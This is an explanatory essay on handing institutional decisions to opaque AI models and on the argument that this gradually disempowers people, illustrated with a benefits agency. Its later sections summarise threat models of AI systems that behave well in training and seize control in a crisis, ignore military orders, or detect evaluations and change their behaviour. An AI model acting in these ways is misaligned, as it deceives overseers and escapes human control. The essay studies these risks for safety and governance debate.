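# Delegation to opaque AI systems and the erosion of human understanding of institutions

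## Opacity, delegation and what it takes to control an institution

Delegation to opaque AI systems means letting AI models advise on, sort, make or design decisions that people used to make, when the people who depend on those decisions cannot follow the models' reasons. It matters most in institutions, which are lasting organisations or sets of rules (agencies, courts, firms, markets) whose decisions bind many people. Lawyers, political scientists, philosophers and AI safety researchers who write about it often worry that people could lose control of their own institutions even if no AI system ever turned against them.

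Suppose a public agency's caseworkers have for decades checked each disability allowance claim against a rulebook. The agency now buys a model, trained on past claims, to help decide new ones. Such arrangements are common and have led to many court cases. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists thirty involving government benefits, including disputes over Medicaid in Idaho, unemployment insurance in Michigan and childcare benefits in the Netherlands.

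### Rulebooks and learned numbers

A rulebook consists of sentences, such as one requiring caseworkers to refuse the allowance to anyone with savings above a stated sum. A claimant can find that sentence, a judge can ask whether it is lawful, and a legislator can propose a different one.

Software can hold rules of this kind too. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) calls such systems "hand-coded" and gives as examples the platforms that Florida, Texas and California have used to determine eligibility for benefits. When these platforms failed, it was typically because programmers had coded rules wrongly or the software had distorted policy. Even written rules are a limited guide, since thousands of them can interact in ways no one can hold in mind. A rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment may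 disadvantage women on maternity leave without mentioning them.

A neural network assesses a benefit claim by arithmetic rather than by written rules. Software first turns the claim into a list of numbers, such as age, rent, months out of work and a code for the diagnosis. The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, passes each sum through a simple function and feeds the results into another layer, which does the same with its own weights. The last layer produces a single figure, such as the estimated probability that the claimant qualifies. A program, not a person, sets the weights during training. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the outcomes of past claims and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The trained network may predict very well, but its treatment of savings is spread across many weights that also affect its treatment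 of rent and age, so a single weight of, say, 0.37 means nothing by itself.

The notation of Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, helps to locate the unreadable part. They write an automated decision as

d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here x̃ stands for the facts on file, which may be wrong; p̂ is the trained model, which turns those facts into a probability; and τ is the threshold, which expresses how much risk of error the agency has chosen to accept. With τ at 0.6, the agency pays a claim that scores 0.64 and refuses one that scores 0.58. The opaque part is p̂, but a claimant can still check her file, and a minister can still change the threshold, without reading the model's weights.

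Some models fall between rulebooks and neural networks because they learn from data but experts can still understand how they work. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania scores families' risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 with a logistic regression, a model with one coefficient per variable, so auditors can see which variables raise the score. Rystrøm and colleagues treat the difference between such "glass-box" models and "black-box" ones as a matter of degree. Large language models raise further problems. An outside company has usually trained them, so the agency does not control how they were built. They will also give a fluent explanation of any decision on request, but it may not match what produced the decision. Interpretability research tries to give more reliable explanations by examining a model's internal computations, but tests are needed to establish how far it had succeeded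 by 2026.

### Where opacity comes from

Early worries about algorithms centred on secrecy. In *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book about search engines, finance and reputation scoring, the law professor Frank Pasquale argued that firms gathered ever more data about the public while the law shielded their own methods from view. He saw that technical complexity made those methods even harder to see, but much of his remedy was to force disclosure.

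A year later Jenna Burrell, who studies technology and society, distinguished three sources of opacity that call for different remedies: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical expertise, and complexity beyond human reasoning. The legal scholar John Danaher describes her scheme in *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Problem of Opacity* (2016), written for SCL, a society of technology lawyers.

In the benefits agency, deliberate secrecy could mean that the vendor refuses to tell a caseworker how the score is produced because the method is a trade secret, or that the agency withholds the criteria for fear that claimants will tailor their forms to them. Danaher thinks the remedy is simple in principle (change the law and open the code) but hard in practice, because companies and governments have an interest in secrecy. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg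 (2026) treat decision-makers as agents of the public who may serve themselves instead, and warn that appeals to trade secrets and the risk of "gaming" can hide biased or careless design. They propose that agencies start by publishing error rates and how errors are distributed across groups. This reveals neither the vendor's method nor how to cheat the system, and if the errors fell unevenly, the agency would have to justify itself or disclose more.

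The sentencing tool COMPAS, which estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is opaque almost entirely because it is secret. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), any reviewer with statistical training could assess it if given access. The Wisconsin Supreme Court did not have that access when it decided *State v. Loomis*. It allowed judges to consult the tool but required written warnings about its limits and barred judges from letting it determine a sentence.

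Even if the agency publishes everything, including the model's weights, a claimant with arthritis and no training in statistics is no better off, and neither is her caseworker. This is opacity through lack of expertise, and it varies from reader to reader. An auditor can understand a file that is meaningless to the person it concerns. In the short term, Danaher suggests that independent experts advise the people affected and that regulators review and license the systems. In the long run, Danaher suggests better education.

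Complexity can make a system opaque even to experts. The vendor's chief engineer knows the code, the training data and the network's layout, but she still cannot say why a given claim scored 0.58. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) attributes this partly to the number of weights and connections, which a competent person may find infeasible to examine in full even if she understands how the machine works. Danaher proposes building simpler systems, though they may be less accurate.

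Cofone and Strandburg think people often overstate how much of the problem comes from complexity, since an agency can disclose a good deal about even the least readable model, such as the characteristics of its training data and the main choices in its design. Rost argues that disclosure stops working for the most advanced models, because recent ones can detect an evaluation and change their behaviour, and even full access to the weights does not resolve the problem. He offers this as a hypothesis, based on one analyst's ratings of six governance arrangements. The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Published error rates could show a legislature that the agency wrongly refuses too many people with chronic pain, but would not explain to one such person why the model refused her. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) argues more generally that accountability requires information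 suited to the body doing the overseeing.

An obvious objection to all this is that nobody could read the caseworker's mind either. United Nations University's *Rational Opacity* concedes that human institutions have always been opaque, but replies that people can question a human judgement and, with persistence, overturn it, whereas a biased algorithm may take millions of decisions a day, too fast for appeals to keep up. The point about scale is fair, but a caseworker who is questioned may give only a rationalisation, while an auditor can run the model a thousand times on the same claim with one fact changed, which no one can do with a caseworker. The comparison therefore depends on what people around the model are able and entitled to do, and that depends heavily on how much the agency has handed over.

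### How much the agency hands over

Researchers classify automation in several ways. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) summarises a scheme by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in which a machine may acquire information, analyse it, select an action or carry one out, each with its own level of automation. *Understanding Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* (Roehl, 2022) describes six types of administrative decision, from minimally automated to fully autonomous. Four degrees of automation capture the differences that matter for the benefits agency.

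At the lowest degree of delegation, the model advises a caseworker by showing her a score or a draft decision, and she signs the decision. Danaher warns that even this arrangement can leave officials with only an illusion of control if the recommendation is opaque. It can also make decisions harder for claimants to challenge because, as *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) observes, they have to find out how the official used the model's recommendation as well as how the model arrived at it.

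A model that sorts claims sends some to quick payment, some to the ordinary queue and some to the fraud team, but refuses none. A claimant who waits five months in the fraud queue is still harmed by the model's output, and she may have no refusal letter to appeal against.

When the model decides, it pays or refuses claims by itself, and staff see a claim only if someone complains. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation restricts such fully automated decisions when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The article does not obviously cover a model that only advises staff or sorts claims.

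At the highest degree of delegation, the model helps to design the policy itself, including who should qualify, what evidence to demand and where to set the threshold. Hoegberg notes in *Automated Decision Making in Public Policy* that such systems could help to establish new policy directions, although most attention goes to their use in carrying policy out. In *Between technochauvinism and human‑centrism*, König and Wenzelburger would let algorithms help choose the means to goals that politicians have already set, but consider it dangerous to let algorithms help set those goals. Yet algorithms can start to shape the goals without anyone deciding that they should. For example, a minister may ask for fewer wrongful payments, and the model then minimises recorded overpayments as a proxy (a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about). That figure leaves out eligible people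 who give up after the agency refuses them, so the choice of measure has in effect set a goal that no one debated.

Delegation and opacity can vary independently. An institution might let a simple, readable rule-based program decide every claim but use a neural network only for advice.

### Understanding, contesting and steering

Controlling an institution takes at least three human capacities. One is understanding, which means knowing why the institution acts as it does. A caseworker needs this every day, because she has to give claimants reasons and can catch a bad decision only if she knows what would justify a sound one.

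Contesting means getting a particular past decision reviewed on the suspicion that it was wrong. Both the claimant and the court that hears her need this. Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish contesting from "recourse", in which a person accepts the decision and changes her circumstances to get a better one next time, as when a borrower who was refused a loan pays off a debt and reapplies.

Steering an institution means changing what it does in general from now on. Legislatures steer the agency through statutes and budgets, and voters steer it indirectly by replacing legislators. Voters need to know roughly what the agency is doing and whom to blame for it, but they don't need the AI model's weights.

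Courts and legislatures have never fully understood the agencies they supervise. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) points out that, in administrative law, judges already find it hard to review the substance of specialised decisions. The law relies instead on stated reasons, set procedures and public participation. This offers some reassurance that institutions can be controlled without being fully understood, but it assumes that an official has reasons for the decision.

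People can still contest a decision when nobody can explain how it was made. Suppose the agency's model refuses a claimant because her file records a stranger's income. She brings her payslips to a tribunal, which orders payment. Her challenge has succeeded, but nobody has learned how the stranger's income got into her file or why the model gave it so much weight, and the next muddled file may produce another refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that incorrect data of this kind is enough to overturn a decision, as is overlooked evidence that should have outweighed the rest, or a conflict between equally good models. If the agency trained ten models on the same records, all equally well supported, and half of them would have paid her, the refusal rests on little more than the choice of model. None of these grounds requires an explanation of p̂. Freiesleben and colleagues contend that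 the usual explanation methods help her less. Being told that a slightly higher rent would have changed the result may expose an error in a similar case without showing that her own refusal was wrong.

Conversely, the agency could send each claimant a perfectly accurate account of its reasons and offer no appeal. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* says that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed." A parliament can also steer a system it no longer understands, at least crudely. If it sees too many wrongful refusals, it can lower the threshold or scrap the model, but it will struggle to correct a specific fault that nobody has located.

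Scrapping the model works only if someone can take over the claims. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) use the term dependency for the problem that an agency becomes less able to take delegated work back as it sheds staff and expertise. In a survey experiment in the United Kingdom, they showed people descriptions of tax, welfare and bail services run with or without AI. Descriptions that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but lowered respondents' sense of control. Descriptions that highlighted dependency, opacity or the lack of a way to appeal lowered both. The experiment did not test how much control people actually have.

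An institution can become dependent on a program that is simple and public. If an agency had dismissed all its caseworkers, people would find it hard to regain control even if anyone could read the program that replaced them. Vendor secrecy, models that no one can read and institutions that no longer need people are therefore separate problems, and solving one may not solve the others. They can also make one another worse, and some researchers fear that they will end in gradual disempowerment, a slow and possibly permanent loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. The question is whether opaque delegation removes people's capacity to understand, contest and steer their institutions, and, where it does, whether they could regain it.

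## The argument that opaque delegation leads to gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case that people could permanently lose this capacity. They ran no experiments but asked what would happen to economies, cultures and states if AI could do nearly all the work that these now need people to do. Their answer doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI capabilities or on an AI system plotting against anyone. They restated the case in *Position* (2025), a paper for a machine-learning conference.

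In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that an AI system does what people want of it. Kulveit and colleagues use the word for whole societies too. An economy is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, which leaves open whether it is just. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce outcomes that people want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
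2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and the systems' dependence on human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both of these weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
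5. The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the rest.
6. If they become misaligned together, people could end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

### Why institutions have needed people

The argument relies most on the claim about dependence. Kulveit and colleagues call deliberate control "explicit" alignment and the effect of dependence "implicit" alignment. In the benefits agency, voters exercise explicit control when they punish a minister for wrongful refusals. But the agency also needs caseworkers to do the work. If the minister ordered them to refuse everyone with a foreign surname, some would object, some would call a newspaper and some would lose the paperwork on purpose. Nobody designed this as a safeguard, and Kulveit and colleagues think its importance is hard to recognise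 because no one has ever seen a state without it.

The same holds for the economy. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of gross domestic product in the United States, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to workers for over a century, so firms mostly pay people and sell to people. If AI did the work, money would no longer go mainly to workers. They would have less to spend, and firms would have less reason to make what they want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to others. The argument made by Kulveit and colleagues depends on the assumption that AI, by contrast, could eventually compete across nearly all cognitive work.

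They also see a limit on how harmful a culture can become, because an ideology that ruined its followers has tended to disappear with them. That limit would no longer hold if AI systems could keep such an ideology in circulation without human followers.

They argue that a government that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble a "rentier state", which lives more on oil revenue or similar income than on taxing its citizens. Rulers of such states can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal, and untaxed citizens take less part in politics. The comparison reverses an argument of the historian Charles Tilly, who held that states became more inclusive largely because they needed their people's taxes, labour and military service. A government funded by AI companies might also have automated police and weapons, and so have less reason to worry that human soldiers would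 refuse to fire on a crowd.

This is an analogy, and oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides their income. Norway grew rich on oil and remained a democracy, presumably because it already had strong institutions when the money arrived. Rich democracies would also have elections and courts in place when AI arrived. But even an oil state needs human clerks and soldiers, so replacing them with AI would remove more of the people's leverage than oil did.

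### A bureaucracy no one can review and law no one can read

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government run largely by AI may make decisions too complex for meaningful human review, and that any review may rely on yet more AI. For example, auditors who have to check four million decisions by a benefits agency's model might buy a second model to do it. If no one can judge which model is right when their results differ, the auditors have gained little beyond a second set of results. Under such a government, elections and oversight boards would continue, and politicians would still vote on bills, but AI systems would have drafted the bills and told the politicians what the existing law was. Some philosophers consider such an "algocracy" illegitimate even if it governs well.

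In a more extreme version, AI systems draft and interpret so much legislation that it becomes better suited to machines than to human readers. Citizens would then need an AI system to find out what the law requires of them. Many people already pay an accountant because they can't follow the tax code, but the accountant and the judge who hears a dispute can still read it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the complexity of legislation as a rough indicator of how well people can still understand it.

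### Why the economy, culture and the state may not correct one another

States regulate markets, voters replace governments, and public opinion restrains both. Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that these checks would provide enough correction.

Influence between these systems can work against people as easily as for them. For decades, tobacco companies used their money to shape both policy and attitudes to smoking. A company that profits from replacing workers could likewise use those profits to lobby against limits on the practice.

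A remedy can also move the problem elsewhere. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens who used to fund the state now depend on it. They lose a source of leverage over the state while it gains leverage over them, so the arrangement works only if the state remains benevolent.

Finally, companies, governments and individuals all have incentives to delegate to AI at the same time. Companies get cheaper work, governments keep up with rival governments, and individuals get tutors and companions who are always available. If all three need other people less for the same reason, none is well placed to rescue the others.

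Jan Kulveit (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, describes how people tend to respond when he explains the gradual disempowerment argument. If he says that wages may collapse, they answer that the state will redistribute. If he says that the state may stop acting in people's interests, they point to culture and democratic institutions, and if he says that culture may drift, they look for an economic or political fix. He grants that each answer is reasonable on its own. His account is anecdotal, as he admits, and it doesn't show that any particular safeguard would fail. But it is fair to ask his critics to identify an institution that would still depend on people after the others no longer did.

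### How measures can improve while results get worse

Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, gave an influential reason why people might not notice and correct the drift in their institutions. He observed that trial and error works well for goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It has no such method for helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants. Institutions already favour measurable goals, and machine learning increases this bias because it can search through vastly more strategies.

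People will therefore give AI systems proxies for what they want, and Christiano expects these proxies to diverge from what people want when they are optimized hard. A police force that aims for fewer complaints and a greater sense of security may at first achieve both by preventing crime, but may eventually do so by suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

The benefits agency's target of fewer recorded overpayments could fail in the same way. Suppose recorded overpayments fall from 5,000 a year to 2,000, while the number of eligible people who wrongly go without benefits rises from 1,000 to 9,000. The minister sees only the fall in overpayments. After an inquiry discovers how many eligible people are going without, the agency adds a target of fewer successful appeals. The model can meet that target by concentrating its refusals on people who rarely appeal, such as those who are very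 ill or read poorly. Training can produce this pattern without anyone instructing the model to do it, and even if the model has no representation of illness.

Christiano thinks people will manage for a while by spotting such problems and improving the proxies. But as the arrangement grows more complex, he expects this work to become too hard for human reasoning, and people to hand it to systems that optimise another proxy. Everyone may never agree at any one point that things have gone wrong, since "appear to be prosperous" is itself one of the easily measured goals, and people really would be getting richer for a time.

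An official who distrusts a measure needs another guide, usually some understanding of how the process works. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for what builds up when people adopt an answer because it works, without knowing why. He takes medicine as his model. The leaflet for the wakefulness drug modafinil states that its mechanism is unknown. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. Both drugs were worth having in the meantime, so taking on intellectual debt can be sensible.

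The drawback of a model that only predicts is that when circumstances change, its users get none of the warning a theory would provide. A theory lets its users work out where to expect trouble, and when its predictions start to fail, they know that something has shifted. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered a photograph of a cat so slightly that it still looked like a cat to any person, but Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence.

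The debt compounds when systems interact. A hundred drugs of unknown mechanism make 4,950 possible pairs, and many more combinations if patients take three at once. AI models interact when one model's output becomes another's data. For example, a benefits agency refuses a claim, the claimant falls behind on her bills, a credit model lowers her score, a landlord's model rejects her, and her frequent changes of address then raise her score in the agency's fraud model. Each model may be predicting accurately, but the fault lies in the loop they form, which no one is responsible for.

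Even very simple systems can behave like this. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an unremarkable used book about flies was on sale on Amazon for just over $1.7 million. Each day, one seller set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Each round multiplied the price by about 1.27, so ten rounds raised it more than tenfold. Both rules were easy to understand, so opacity did not cause the absurd price. But Eisen could diagnose the problem from a few days of public prices only because each rule was a single multiplication. If two large neural networks had produced the same runaway prices, he would have had much more trouble finding out why.

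### The argument in six premises

None of these writers sets out the argument about opaque delegation as a single chain. The following is a reconstruction from their work:

1. Competition rewards institutions that delegate decisions to AI models.
2. People cannot inspect the models well enough to follow their reasons.
3. As delegation grows, people therefore lose their knowledge of why the institution acts as it does.
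4. Without that knowledge, they cannot detect or correct its drift away from what they want.
5. Meanwhile the institution loses the skills and staff it would need to take the decisions back, so reversal becomes costly.
6. The drift spreads to other institutions and becomes permanent.

The conclusion is that people lose influence over their institutions for good, though no one chose this and no AI system sought it.

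Some of the premises are better supported than others. Competition clearly puts pressure on a trading firm that spends years training each person, because its rivals can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. It puts less pressure on a benefits agency, because claimants can't go to another one. Kulveit and colleagues point instead to budgets and rivalry between states, which are real pressures but act more slowly. The premise that no one can inspect the models depends on current methods, and better ones could make it false.

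Independently collected error rates can reveal some drift even in an unreadable model, so lost knowledge does not always lead to undetected drift. Christiano's account supports the narrower conclusion that people will miss drift in things they do not measure, or measure only through the drifting system. That could still include much of what people want from a government, such as fair treatment or the sense that someone has listened, because these things are hard to measure.

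The most ordinary premise is the loss of skills and staff, which researchers have begun to describe in mathematical models of growing dependence on AI advice. Kulveit and colleagues add that this loss can begin before AI is in use. If young people expect AI to do a job, fewer of them will train for it and fewer firms will pay for the training, which makes automation harder to avoid.

The permanence of disempowerment is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Kulveit and colleagues argue in detail that drift can spread from one institution to another, but plenty of bad arrangements have spread widely and later collapsed. They expect this one to last because it would not need people, whereas earlier regimes all did and failed if they did not meet basic human needs. This reason depends on people's leverage over institutions, which is not in any of the six premises.

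### How much depends on opacity

The reconstructed argument is about what people know, whereas Kulveit and colleagues' argument is mostly about what people can withhold, namely their labour, taxes and obedience. Opacity does not appear in any of their six claims. One can vary knowledge and leverage separately and see what changes, although the two arguments are easy to confuse because they have the same conclusion.

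Making every model readable would help people to organise earlier and bring better cases, and would make it harder for ministers to blame the machine, but it would not restore the agency's need for caseworkers or the government's need for taxpayers. A woman whom the agency has refused could trace the refusal to a threshold, and the threshold to a minister who wanted to save money and had nothing to fear from people like her, and still be unable to do much about it. Similarly, citizens of a rentier state may know exactly where the oil money comes from and who receives it, yet have little power to change this.

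If the models stayed opaque but people kept their leverage, the agency would still have enough trained caseworkers to process claims by hand, the government would still depend on taxes from wages, and its soldiers would still be human. A bad model could do serious harm for years, as investigations of welfare scandals have found that even much simpler systems did. But once people learned of the harm, they could vote the government out or strike, and the caseworkers could take over the claims. Medicine works roughly like this, since doctors prescribe some drugs whose workings no one can explain, and regulators can withdraw a drug without first finding out how it works.

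That second case is somewhat too optimistic. Leverage doesn't help people who don't know they need it, and voters seldom remove a government whose figures keep improving. Opacity may also reduce their leverage. A trainee caseworker can learn from a rulebook or from an older colleague's reasons, but very little from a score of 0.58 with no explanation. An agency that wants to be able to do without its opaque model therefore has to train people separately, and has to justify that expense every year in which nothing goes wrong.

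On balance, the underlying cause of gradual disempowerment seems to be the loss of leverage, and opacity seems to make disempowerment harder to notice. Opacity also speeds it up, because institutions lose more skill and staff the longer people take to notice. This applies to the permanent loss of influence. In the smaller and more common case where a claimant cannot find out why a model refused her claim, the model's opacity may be the whole cause of her problem.

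Success in interpretability would therefore not by itself resolve the concern Kulveit and colleagues raise. They propose requiring AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, but this is one of many proposals, including mandatory human oversight, progressive taxes on AI revenue and AI delegates that argue for a person's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get around it. They say no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

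### How this differs from a single misaligned agent

Gradual disempowerment can happen even if every AI system does what its operator asked. The agency's model may minimise recorded overpayments and the drafting system may produce the bill the minister wanted, yet their combined effect can still drift away from what people want. The more familiar fear about AI is that one very capable system, with goals its makers did not intend, will behave well until it is strong enough to take control, and then do so. In that case, giving the system the right goals would remove the danger.

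Better interpretability would do more against a scheming agent than against gradual disempowerment. Engineers who could read a scheming system's internal computations might find the plan and shut the system down. But they might find nothing wrong even if they could read every model in the benefits agency, because the problem is the choice of measures and who still has the power to change them.

The second half of Christiano's essay falls somewhere between the two. He suggests that training could produce systems that seek influence, since behaving well in training is a good way to gain it. Such systems would make themselves useful for years and turn on people only when some crisis had made recovery impossible. Or there might be no visible catastrophe, and a general would one day give an order that the automated army ignored. Christiano sees no clear line between a system whose proxy has broken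 down and one that has stopped pursuing its proxy. Opacity would matter a great deal here, because the officials in charge might not be able to tell which kind of system they were facing.

Solving the problem of misaligned agents would not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, considers it a major danger even if humanity survives the faster dangers from AI, and he knows of no good proposal for dealing with it.

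### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only positive feedback, which reinforces a change, and leave out the negative feedback that would slow it. Historically, people who lost out because of a new technology have resisted it. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. During its 2023 contract dispute, the Writers Guild of America demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička can imagine a political conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry and people it has pushed aside.

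He adds that the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect or halt its development, even before people are harmed. He calls this a "social singularity". He also argues that countries would not all follow the same path. The European Union, China and the United States already regulate AI differently, so he doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it.

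This seriously weakens the claim of permanence and any picture of a smooth decline, but it weakens the claim about incentives less. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Resistance also relies on the leverage that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose, since a strike works by withholding labour that an employer needs. If they are right, people could resist most effectively early on, when they had the least evidence that they needed to. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-equipped security forces to prevent unrest, though, as Jedlička complains, they give little attention to how such a conflict would unfold.

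People also have to know what to resist. The textile workers could see the looms, but someone who has spent five months in a fraud queue may never learn that a model put her there, and may blame the caseworker, the minister or other claimants. Christiano expects strong but badly directed popular movements for reform. A society could therefore have plenty of the conflict that Jedlička describes without correcting the fault that provoked it. Jedlička accepts that some paths may end in disempowerment, and that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupts them.

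A related objection is that a slow problem can wait. Tom Davidson (2025), in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people will understand the process much better once it is under way, and will have powerful AI to help them respond. A coup or an AI takeover, by contrast, might leave no time to respond. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, provided that reversal remains practical. If the benefits agency dismisses its last experienced caseworkers in the third year and discovers the problem in the tenth, it will understand the process better but will no longer have the caseworkers it needs to reverse it.

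### The missing steps

Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting, finds both Christiano's essay and *Gradual Disempowerment* hand-wavy. He sees no clear sequence of steps from a world with many strong AI systems to one that people no longer control, and no model of which factors would lead to that outcome rather than a better one. AI systems might manage complexity and coordinate much better than people do, in which case life could improve under them. Inequality might also grow without humanity as a whole losing control. If some factor is decisive, Gooen would expect researchers to be able to name and track it, for instance by testing how wise the most widely used AI services are.

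Readers of Kulveit's post on shell games made similar requests. One commenter wanted worked examples instead of abstract argument. The commenter suggested that if someone objects that the state will step in, defenders of the argument should think through what the state might look like in five years. Another replied that any detailed story is bound to be improbable, and put the chance of anything like the story he had attempted at 0.1 per cent.

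Both have a point. An epidemiologist can expect a disease to spread without knowing who will infect whom, but she has measured how fast it passes from person to person. The theory of gradual disempowerment has no equivalent figure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest things to measure, including AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They do not say what values should cause alarm, and they list the location of any tipping point as an open question. For now, Gooen's objection is a good reason not to attach a confident probability to the scenario, but a weaker reason to ignore it, since the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe are mostly familiar and only their combined strength is in doubt.

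### Would AI advisers warn people?

Davidson raises a different objection. If AI systems are aligned and truthful, leaders will have superhuman advisers warning them that their present course ends in disaster. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and the dozens of people who run them have strong reasons to keep control. They also deal with one another repeatedly, which makes agreements easier to keep because anyone who breaks one can expect retaliation.

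He finds the economic argument no more convincing, because when wages disappear, people who own capital will still earn from it, AI systems can invest for them, and governments can tax what the AI systems earn. He concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people holding extreme power. In notes he calls very rough, he guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power even though researchers have solved alignment are ten times less likely than either of those.

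Davidson's alternative would not be much better for most people. If a few dozen executives and officials control the models that run the state, a claimant in the fraud queue has still lost her influence over the state. His objection challenges the claim that everyone would be disempowered, but not the weaker claim that nearly everyone might be.

He also asks whether handing over decisions would be bad at all, since people are selfish and often incompetent, and aligned AI might govern better and give people more of what they want. Matthew Barnett, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025), goes further and suggests that peaceful disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view. He compares it to the decline of the aristocracy, which few people now regret. These arguments support the view that the result might be good, but they do not show that people could change it if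 it turned out badly.

Kulveit's main reply to the hope for AI advisers is to question whom they would serve. He argues that companies and governments will build superhuman AI, rather than individuals building it to represent themselves, and that by then weaker AI systems will already have changed what those organisations want and how much they need people. In a reply under Davidson's post, he adds that people can keep formal power but lose real influence. The British tax authority, for example, collects revenue in the King's name, but the King has very little say in it. A government's AI might serve the state as an institution, in which case the officials nominally in charge would only approve its decisions. Or it might serve one leader personally, which would amount to dictatorship.

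Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, so the comparison seems to fit a violent takeover better than a gradual loss of power. Davidson asked why the officials would not see what was coming and change the AI's goals. Neither he nor Kulveit settles this question, and it may be their biggest disagreement. Davidson thinks a few identifiable people control a state, while Kulveit thinks the person at the top often serves the organisation more than they control it.

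Davidson then makes the strongest case he can against his own position. Customers may prefer AI that flatters them. Companies may stop selling candid models because candour makes the companies look bad, and governments may want advice that justifies what they are already doing to compete. Researchers would know how to make AI truthful, but hardly anyone would use truthful AI, and nobody would be warned. He found this more persuasive than he had expected. He still doubts that the danger is large, because AI will have to be truthful wherever people can check it, and that truthfulness may carry over to questions where they can't.

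Opacity could weaken that last hope. A minister can test an AI adviser against last year's tax receipts, but she cannot test its forecast of how automating the civil service will affect the country over thirty years. If she cannot read the model either, she may be unable to tell an accurate forecast from a falsely reassuring one. Davidson describes a version of this problem between states. One country's AI could verify that another's will keep an agreement only by examining the other AI's code and training data, which the other country would refuse to allow for fear of giving away its secrets. Readable models would make it much easier to know which warnings to believe while there was still time to act on them, though they would not give people back their leverage.

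## The argument that government by systems no one understands is illegitimate

Suppose no one can follow the reasoning of the benefits agency's model, but it gets 7 claims in 100 wrong, whereas the caseworkers it replaced got 12 wrong. The agency handles 400,000 claims a year, so it now makes 20,000 fewer wrong decisions each year. No group of claimants does worse than before. Anyone who fears gradual disempowerment might worry about what this agency will become. Some political philosophers argue that even if the agency never changes, it has already lost some of its legitimacy, meaning its right to make decisions that bind people.

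### The right to make binding decisions

A benefits agency can stop a person's income or demand money back, and courts will enforce its decisions. A gang that collects protection money can also make people pay, but it has no right to. Political legitimacy is whatever gives the agency that right.

Social scientists often use "legitimacy" in another sense. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) follows the political theorist David Beetham and defines it as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its exercise is rightful. Abiri expects even accurate decisions to look arbitrary to people who can't tell why a system made them. That is a claim about public opinion, which could also move the other way. In the experiment by Wuttke and colleagues, talk of efficiency raised trust. The public might accept or reject the agency's model without good reason.

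Philosophers ask whether people ought to accept government by systems no one understands. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises opponents of automated decisions for appealing to legitimacy without drawing on the philosophical work about it. Much of that work concerns the relative importance of results and procedures. Instrumentalists hold that a way of making decisions is legitimate to the extent that it achieves good results, such as less crime or poverty. Proceduralists look at how decisions are made, including whether the people affected can understand the process and contribute to it.

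In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher rejects the view that legitimacy depends only on results and the view that it depends only on procedure. The first would let a court mistreat witnesses whenever this made its verdicts more accurate. Under the second, a respectful process would remain legitimate however bad its decisions were. He prefers a mixed view, in which a gain in either results or procedure may have to be weighed against a loss in the other.

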